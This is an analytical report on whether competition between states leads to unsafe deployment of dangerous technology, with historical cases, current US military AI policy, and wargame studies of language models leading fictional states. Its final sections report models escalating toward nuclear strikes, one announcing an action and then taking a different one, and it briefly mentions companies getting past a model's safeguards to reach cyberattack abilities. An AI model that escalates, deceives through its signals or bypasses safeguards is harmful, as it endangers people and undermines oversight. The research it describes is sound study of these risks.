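On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had removed a clogged exhaust filter and run the machines for several hours without replacing it.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports 66 deaths, a count based on gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a government compensation list of 68 names, because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Most victims had spent their days in a strip about 4 kilometres long, directly downwind of the laboratory. Dhawan and colleagues also cite witnesses who put the toll at about 105 and an article that put it as high as 1,000. The higher figure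 is hard to reconcile with the gravestones and the compensation list, which match closely. However, some deaths inside Compound 19 may be missing because the researchers did no interviews there.

The Soviet Union was making anthrax in a city of 1.2 million people because of the Cold War, but there is little sign that it was rushing the work. Workers had complained of clogged filters and neglected maintenance, which can happen as easily in a slow programme as in a fast one.

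Secrecy probably made the outbreak worse. Doctors didn't confirm anthrax until 11 April, by which time at least 14 people had died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Reports of the outbreak reached the West the following year and, according to the National Security Archive, further damaged relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. An accident in a secret weapons programme can therefore also worsen the rivalry that led to it.

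The leak would have had to be far larger to kill tens of thousands of people. Between 1% and 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the strip fell ill. Even 10,000 deaths would have been about 0.8% of the whole city, so the spores would have had to reach nearly every district about as densely as they reached that factory.

### The influenza of 1977

In early 1976 a swine influenza virus of the H1N1 type infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The US government feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and started to vaccinate the whole country, and other countries began their own H1N1 research. The swine virus never spread beyond the base. But in May 1977 a different H1N1 virus appeared in north-eastern China and then spread worldwide. It was nearly identical to human strains from around 1950 that had since died out. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as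 they spread, so this one had almost certainly been stored in a freezer since then.

Rozo and Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compare three explanations for the return of H1N1 influenza in 1977: a laboratory accident, a failed vaccine trial and deliberate release as a weapon. They favour the vaccine trial. Many samples of the virus could not multiply at higher temperatures, which is typical of strains weakened for use in live vaccines. The virus also appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time, which doesn't fit a single laboratory leak. The virologist Peter Palese reported that China's leading influenza expert had told him of trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. This testimony is second-hand, and Rozo and Gronvall consider the origin unproven.

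Burke (2024), in *How an accidental virus release triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'*, is more confident that the virus came from an accidental release in China. Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, argue that fear of a pandemic caused the real one. Experts had seen part of the danger in April 1976, when a World Health Organization meeting urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix virus because several researchers were already planning them (*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*).

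If this account is right, the pandemic was an accident caused by haste, but governments were hurrying to fight a disease, not competing with each other. The same is true of the accident with a polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, which Dhawan and colleagues include among their cases. In 1955, US regulators licensed the new vaccine within a day, under political pressure. Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus, which paralysed 164 people and killed 10.

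Both the origin and the death toll of the 1977 influenza are uncertain. Pielke's *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* puts the toll at about 700,000. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal influenza. That rate comes from American records, but if it held for the world's 4.2 billion people, the toll would be about 210,000. Seasonal influenza caused 294,000 to 518,000 deaths from respiratory illness a year between 2002 and 2011, according to an estimate cited by Our World in Data. Some people killed by the 1977 virus might otherwise have died of the older strain circulating at the same time, so the number of additional deaths may be lower than either estimate of the 1977 toll.

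### Deaths from nuclear testing

Rivalry is easiest to see in atmospheric nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

Some of the harm came from mistakes. In 1954 American designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died within months.

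But most of the estimated deaths are from cancers caused by small doses of radiation around the world. Nobody can identify the victims, so researchers multiply the total dose by an assumed risk per unit. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaigning group, estimated 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. These figures assume that a thousandth of a dose carries a thousandth of the risk. If very small doses do less harm than that, the toll could be far lower.

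Even the estimate for 2000 is well within the claimed range for AI. Averaged over the 35 years of atmospheric testing, it comes to about 12,000 deaths for each year's tests. But governments continued the tests after scientists had warned about fallout, so the tests were not accidents. They are evidence that states in a rivalry will accept many deaths if the victims are scattered and cannot be identified.

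### Mistakes by machines and by crews

Maas and colleagues trace the military use of automated weapons back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War. Two well-documented failures involved air defence systems that tracked aircraft and helped crews decide whether to fire.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was a fighter descending towards them. They were under fire and expected an attack, and the shootdown came only seven minutes after the airliner took off. The equipment also contributed. The large screens didn't show altitude, so operators had to read it from a smaller display and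 compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, and an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. In both cases the software erred first, classifying the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification. In the F/A-18 case, by later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the system was set to fire automatically.

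The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that training had taught Patriot crews to trust the software. This was dangerous because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Iraq fired very few ballistic missiles. Even if the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets.

Neither failure is good evidence about racing. The United States didn't rush Aegis into service to keep up with Iran, or the Patriot to keep up with Iraq. But the Vincennes case shows the danger of using a system in unfamiliar conditions. Designers built Aegis mainly for battles with Soviet forces on the open ocean, and the Navy used it in a narrow gulf with heavy airliner traffic.

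In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported an American attack with five missiles. Stanislav Petrov doubted the report partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and later said it had been rushed into service. If he was right about that, this may have been the Cold War's most dangerous case of haste, although nobody died.

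The other famous near miss, on 27 October 1962 during the Cuban missile crisis, had little to do with machines. American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one member of the crew, the captain ordered the torpedo readied, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped talk him out of it. Other accounts suggest the submarine never came that close to firing.

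These two episodes are weak evidence that human judgement is a reliable safeguard. If each had carried a 50% chance of nuclear war, the world would still have had a 25% chance of surviving both. The actual risk was probably lower, since Petrov's superiors would have had to believe the warning and then order a launch, but we can't tell from two lucky outcomes how much lower. Human approval also failed to save Flight 655, whose crew might have survived if the officers on the Vincennes had relied more on their equipment.

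### Limits that rivals accepted

Less than a year after the Cuban crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty required little trust because each side could detect the other's explosions from abroad. It also let countries keep developing weapons by testing underground. France and China didn't sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty still ended most of the fallout, though the arms race continued.

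Rivals can also benefit from each other's safety devices. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use a stolen weapon or fire one without permission. That December a Pentagon official described such safeguards in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them, which would make both countries safer without helping either win a war.

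Commanders may resist safety measures that could slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that they would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Unlike the test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed. It prohibited a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Brickley notes in *Matthew Meselson* that the anthrax that escaped in Sverdlovsk came from work that broke the treaty. Cheating was easy to hide because germ weapons and vaccines need similar equipment. Rozo and Gronvall describe a Soviet factory that made influenza vaccine above ground while scientists studied plague in guarded facilities below.

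A treaty on AI safety would face a similar problem, because an inspector can't easily tell from outside a building whether the software inside has passed its tests. Inspection isn't needed for safety methods that a rival would want to copy anyway, such as the locks.

### Whether the tolls reach tens of thousands

| Case | Estimated deaths | Uncertainty | Did rivalry cause haste? |
|---|---|---|---|
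| R-16 explosion, 1960 | 92 | 54 to 150 | Partly |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | 1 | None | Partly |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | 66 | Claims of up to 1,000 | Rivalry, but little sign of haste |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | None | No |
| Patriot losses, 2003 | 3 | None | No |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1945 to 1980 | 430,000 by 2000 | Possibly far fewer; 2.4 million eventually | Rivalry, but the tests were deliberate |
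| Influenza, 1977 | 700,000 | Perhaps 210,000 or fewer; origin unproven | Haste, but from fear of a disease |

About 450 people died in the five cases with identifiable victims, less than 5% of the 10,000 deaths at the low end of the claimed range. The highest estimates bring the total to about 1,450. None of these cases is a documented accident in which haste caused by competition with a rival state killed tens of thousands of people.

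If deliberate nuclear testing counts as unsafe deployment and the estimates of cancer deaths are right, rivalry between states has already led to an unsafe deployment that killed hundreds of thousands of people, though both points are disputed. The 1977 influenza would be another example if new evidence showed that a vaccine trial caused it and that the trial was rushed because of military competition. So far, there is some evidence that a trial caused the outbreak, but almost none that military competition rushed it.

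Technological accidents can kill on this scale without any rivalry between states. When the Banqiao dam in China collapsed in a typhoon in 1975, about 26,000 people drowned by the official count. Other estimates, which include deaths from famine and disease, are several times higher. The builders had rejected a hydrologist's advice to give the dam more sluice gates.

These cases are a biased sample. People write about rushed launches that ended in disaster and seldom about those that went well, so we can't use these cases to calculate how often haste ends in deaths. Secrecy biases the sample the other way, by hiding accidents. The Soviet Union hid the truth about the R-16 explosion for almost three decades, and China kept the Banqiao death toll secret for years, so there may be serious accidents that outsiders still don't know about.

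AI may differ from these cases most in how far a failure can spread. The R-16 could kill only the people around it, and the anthrax mostly harmed people in a narrow strip downwind. The virus and the fallout, which may have killed hundreds of thousands, both travelled around the world. A fault in an AI system could also appear in many places at once, because every copy would share it. To kill as many people, though, those copies would have to control something lethal, such as weapons or a power grid, or help somebody make a pathogen.

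## How governments are deploying AI under competition now

The US government publishes much more about military AI than China does. Unlike the Soviet Union in the Cold War, it publishes much of its thinking within months, and its auditors publish the problems they find. Outsiders can therefore check whether competition is already changing how the US tests and uses these systems.

### The American argument for speed

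On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent Pentagon leaders a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It treats military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hegseth didn't define the word or say how imperfect alignment could be before he would stop, so the sentence reveals his priorities but not his limits. His orders are more specific:

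- The Pentagon should have the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" to fast fielding. The list of blockers includes test and evaluation, next to slow hiring and contracting.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute.
- The department's AI office must rank projects by speed and impact.

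In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers to AI development as "operational risks". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department's strategy measures success by how fast it adopts AI rather than how reliable the AI is. The objection is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of AI's impact on missions, and an unreliable system would presumably do badly on those. However, he did not ask for a count of errors or accidents.

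Hegseth also believes that the United States is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, being ahead gives a competitor more room for testing. Hegseth draws the opposite conclusion, perhaps because he expects the lead to shrink quickly or thinks imperfect alignment would do little damage. The strategy contains no estimate of how quickly the lead will shrink or how much damage imperfect alignment would do.

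The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, combines the same motive with more attention to safety. Trump wrote that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and he told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But he also required rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI systems, and gave officials 120 days to propose standard test methods.

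### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It is meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them before troops receive them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

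A waiver could be unusually good evidence of irresponsible deployment, because it would leave a record of which check the Pentagon skipped and why. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress now requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including its reason and expected duration. But the committees might not publish these notices, and the urgent need behind a waiver could come from a war already under way as easily as from a race between states.

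Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. There is no public sign of a new version. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hasty rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that a Senate committee has since approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

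### Fewer testers and quicker approvals

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut staff. Based on figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month. By January 2026 the total had risen to 45. The number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO found several reasons for that drop.

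These figures cover all kinds of weapons, and most of the programs may have little to do with AI. Oversight is thinnest for the programs the Pentagon is trying to field fastest. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 fast-track programs, even though it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that oversight.

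A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), examines how the Pentagon carries out its own guidance on responsible AI. The number of AI uses across the department has reached 378. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan by April, and the team in charge had filled three of its ten posts.

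The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including systems that recognise targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The officials were comparing their projects with the Pentagon's own standard, so their answers are better evidence of irresponsible deployment than an outsider's view of what is safe. But some of the projects were at an early stage, the principles are guidance and not binding rules, and ten projects are a small sample of 378.

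The clearest recent case of shorter checks concerns defences against drones. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered quicker approvals, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the changes. Some only remove duplication, such as a rule that stops one service from repeating a safety review already done for the same system and use. Others accept more risk by letting troops use a system under an interim approval before the paperwork is complete, if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which probably makes refusing harder than approving.

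Officials gave different reasons for these changes, and most of the reasons don't mention a rival.

| Change | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|
| Cuts to the weapons-testing office, May 2025 | Removing duplicate functions and those the law doesn't require |
| No meetings of the responsible AI council from late 2024 to August 2025 | Other work, such as guidance on generative AI |
| Unfilled responsible AI posts, 2026 | A reorganisation |
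| Board with power to waive requirements, January 2026 | A race with adversaries |
| Faster counter-drone approvals, September 2026 | Drone threats to troops |

There is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to move faster because of rivals and that it has weakened some checks, but the motive and the weakened checks rarely appear in the same decision. An administration that dislikes bureaucracy might have cut the same posts without any rival. It might also mention China to justify cuts it wanted anyway, so even a stated motive doesn't prove that competition caused them.

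An observer would need a case like Blue's cancelled trials to isolate the effect of rivalry. None of these documents contains one. Governments would probably classify such a case, so its absence from these documents is weak evidence that such cases never happen.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also gave officials 180 days to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the company considered Claude unsafe for both uses. The Pentagon replied that once it has bought a technology, it must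 be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier can't decide which operations to allow.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached different results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models and concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. She noted that days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat, he had proposed using emergency powers to make it supply its technology.

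The Pentagon won the second case, which concerned a different legal rule, by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court in Washington decided that officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon thought its contract covered. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic said afterwards that it was considering further review.

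The dispute was about who sets the limits on military AI, and neither court found that the Pentagon was about to field an untested autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to a weapon that used Claude. But a supplier's refusal is also a safety check, and it may be the only one from people who know the model's weaknesses in detail. Other suppliers have now seen the consequences a company can face for refusing.

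### Chinese plans and doubts

Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentised", with AI shaping how armies gather information, decide and fight. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Like Hegseth's strategy, these texts express a wish to catch up or lead, but they contain no comparable statement that speed matters more than alignment.

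China asks for caution in its diplomatic papers. In a December 2021 position paper, it called for human control over weapons that use AI and warned against seeking absolute military advantage. A 2022 paper was much narrower, describing the autonomous weapons that China would find unacceptable as ones that, among other things, operate without any human involvement, learn by themselves and can't be stopped once launched. A weapon with an off switch could fall outside this definition, so China could support a ban on unacceptable weapons and still build nearly any autonomous weapon it wanted.

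Chinese specialists also have doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on the subject for a 2024 report. Many of the writers worried that the systems were not trustworthy enough, and some feared unintended escalation. Party leaders who want tight control over the army have a further reason to distrust a machine that might behave unpredictably. But writers in any army may stress problems to win money for solving them.

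No Chinese auditor publishes staffing figures for weapons testers, so outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese military shortens its trials. Trump's memorandum states that competitors neglect human oversight but gives no evidence. American officials who believe this claim will feel pressure to lower their own standards, even if it is false. If Chinese officials suspect the same of the United States, they can cite Hegseth's published strategy as evidence.

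### Targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armies have already used AI to help choose or hit targets. The best-documented example is Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. *+972 Magazine* described it in April 2024, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members. The army had reportedly checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90% of them correct. One officer said that after that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

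The Israeli military disputes this, describing Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and saying that analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' figures are right, the 10% error rate means Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but nobody has established how many of them the army attacked or killed. The officers also said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Those deaths resulted from a human decision, but a system that supplied targets faster would have let the army apply it more often.

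Rivalry between states doesn't explain Israel's use of Lavender, because Hamas had no comparable system for Israel to keep up with. The officers described pressure from commanders to produce more targets, a wartime demand that would exist without any AI race.

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between drones and their pilots, so developers have added software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone for the last stretch. Better jamming by one side gives the other a reason to hand more of the flight to software. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

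Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. This figure is almost useless for estimating how often AI accidents happen, because people pilot most of these drones and the soldiers they kill are usually the intended targets. There is no reliable public count of the relevant accidents, in which the software locks on to the wrong vehicle or person.

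The United States has used AI in its targeting work for longer. Its Maven system, which dates from 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video so that analysts know where to look. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that in March 2026, a month after Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. This shows that a model is hard to remove once an army depends on it. The article doesn't establish whether Claude helped choose any particular target, what checks people made, or whether anyone died because of an error.

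### Where governments have held back

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that states do not always put advantage before safety. But the two leaders gave up little, because neither wanted to give that decision to a machine and the agreement includes no way to check compliance. It also does not cover the systems that inform the decision, so Blue would still comply if its early-warning system raised a false alarm and a person ordered a launch in response.

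Wider declarations have lost support. At the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed that summit's document but China didn't. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves relative to an adversary.

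A state can refuse to sign a declaration without deciding to deploy unsafe weapons. The United States had more detailed rules in Directive 3000.09 than any of these declarations contained. But the summits gave each power an easy way to reassure the other, and both have now declined to use it.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the country's most advanced AI, two new models called Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company responded by switching the models off for everyone. The dispute began after Amazon and five other companies found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave users the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'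 triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The government lifted the ban on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which at first went only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

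In these cases, a government slowed its leading companies while it believed it was in a race. But the ban lasted less than three weeks, and its terms would have let Americans keep using a model with a known flaw. A government trying to stay ahead of China would also want to keep a cyberweapon away from foreigners. The episode suggests that competition can favour caution when a dangerous system might help the rival, but it gives less reason to expect caution when the danger comes from the government's own use.

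### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, has argued for years that there is no AI arms race. An arms race, in the usual sense, requires rivals to raise military spending sharply in response to each other. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre pointed out that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He prefers the term "adoption competition", because several countries can obtain similar technology and the advantage goes to the armed forces that reorganise to use it well.

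Hegseth announced the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is meant to build autonomous systems and supply them to the rest of the armed forces, and that its leaders are already working to short deadlines.

In an essay summarised by CNAS (2019), his think tank, Scharre warned that believing in a race could make every country rush to deploy unsafe AI systems. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) repeated the warning about cutting tests short. This is compatible with his rejection of the arms race theory, because shorter tests save money, so a race to the bottom on safety wouldn't show up as a rise in defence spending.

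The budget share may also understate the competition. Hegseth's strategy relies on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI, most of which the Pentagon doesn't pay for. Scharre could answer that companies invest this money mainly to sell products and would do so without any military rivalry. But his warning about beliefs has become more urgent since he made it. The perception that worried him is now official policy, since the January strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race".

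The American documents show only one side of a possible race to the bottom. The United States has loosened some checks and justifies its hurry partly by what it thinks its rivals are doing. There is no public evidence that China has loosened its own checks in response. Competition could still push one state alone to deploy unsafe AI, as Scharre fears, and in the models one reckless state can be enough to cause a disaster.

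Scharre told TIME that accidents with military AI will happen, but acknowledged that this is a minority concern among national security specialists, who tend to put staying ahead first. Their position makes sense if rivals will race whatever the United States does, but it is weaker if poor testing also makes weapons less useful. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the military should treat responsible AI and operationally effective AI as the same thing. That would give militaries a selfish reason to test, but the reason is weakest for rare failures, which may not appear until a system has been in service for years.

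Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and recommends "circuit breakers" instead. In stock markets, circuit breakers halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Military circuit breakers would have to stop automated forces from escalating a conflict before people could step in, and each side would need some confidence that the other's would work.

Critics such as the AI Now Institute, a research group, argue that AI companies talk about China to avoid regulation at home. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to shield companies from state AI laws and to protect their use of copyrighted material for training. It warned that the AI race would effectively be over if only Chinese developers had free access to that material. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that requiring government approval before releasing AI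 models would be disastrous for American leadership.

A company can profit from a true argument, so its motive doesn't prove it wrong. Companies also don't always choose less restriction. Anthropic, which also warns about Chinese AI, gave up military business to keep its two limits. The companies' case is weakest where it implies that Chinese developers face no rules. Since August 2023, China has required firms to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government if they offer the public generative AI that can influence opinion. Those rules are mostly about controlling political content, and they don't cover military systems.

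## Simulated crises and race games

Researchers have used games to study the risks of deploying AI in a hurry, because government documents can't show how a rushed system would behave in a crisis. In crisis games, a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that produces text) leads a fictional state, and researchers record whether it escalates. In race games, players choose between speed and safety while a rival does the same. The two kinds of game cover separate risks, since a model might escalate even after years of testing, and a state might rush a model into service that then behaves well.

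### Language models in charge of states

For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran 150 games with five models. In each game, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Every turn, each copy wrote its reasoning and picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A third of the games began after an invasion, a third after a cyberattack and a third without any incident.

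The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over a game. GPT-3.5 escalated most. In the games without an opening incident, its average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare for most models, at roughly 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and none for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training in safety and following instructions, once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it," and such strikes made up about 7% of its actions.

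All the models also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed and gained political stability under the rules. This is an arms race only in the quantity of weapons, and no nation could choose to field a weapon before testing it.

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Kenneth Payne of King's College London found much less aggression. He gave models short geopolitical dilemmas in which they could negotiate, match the rival's move or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions, and Payne called the earlier warnings overly simplistic. Six months later, he published a longer simulation in which models used nuclear weapons in almost every game.

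### One nuclear crisis, turn by turn

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and themselves, over a total of 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's announcement or action until the turn was over.

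The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number, which the models didn't see, with 1000 for all-out nuclear war. Territory shifted towards whichever side chose the action with the higher number. He also built in accidents, so that any nuclear-level action, even a threat, had a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the one the model chose.

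In one game, GPT-5.2 faced Gemini in a scenario about regime survival. The briefing warned each leader that defeat would mean the end of the government and the nation's independence, and it set a limit of 20 turns. Neither side had a meaningful lead at the start. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 spent the first 18 turns mostly threatening more than it did. The game then ended as follows:

| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What GPT-5.2 did |
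|---|---|---|
| 17 | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) |
| 18 | A nuclear threat against Gemini's forces (350) | A conventional assault (80) |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | Chose the same (725), but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war (1000) |

By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory, which alone decided the winner, and had one more turn to recover. It chose strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini expected a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats. The accident then raised the strikes by three steps, the most the rules allow, to an attack on Gemini's capital and cities. Some of the paper's footnotes list all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text makes clear that it chose the limited strikes.

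Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for bluffing. But GPT-5.2's last announcement was honest, and Gemini couldn't have seen it in time, so desperation explains the move just as well.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. A team that tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious. Rushing a model into use could therefore make escalation more likely, because shortened testing may leave out the conditions in which the model becomes dangerous.

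### How often models choose nuclear weapons

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but that figure counts every action numbered 450 or higher. Two of those actions are threats to destroy cities, so the 95% may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. No model ever chose any of the eight listed concessions.

Each game also contains many decisions, and the models made about 650 in total. Payne counts 28 at or above the tactical level that were followed by another turn. Even if every final move was also at that level, such decisions would make up only about 11% of the total.

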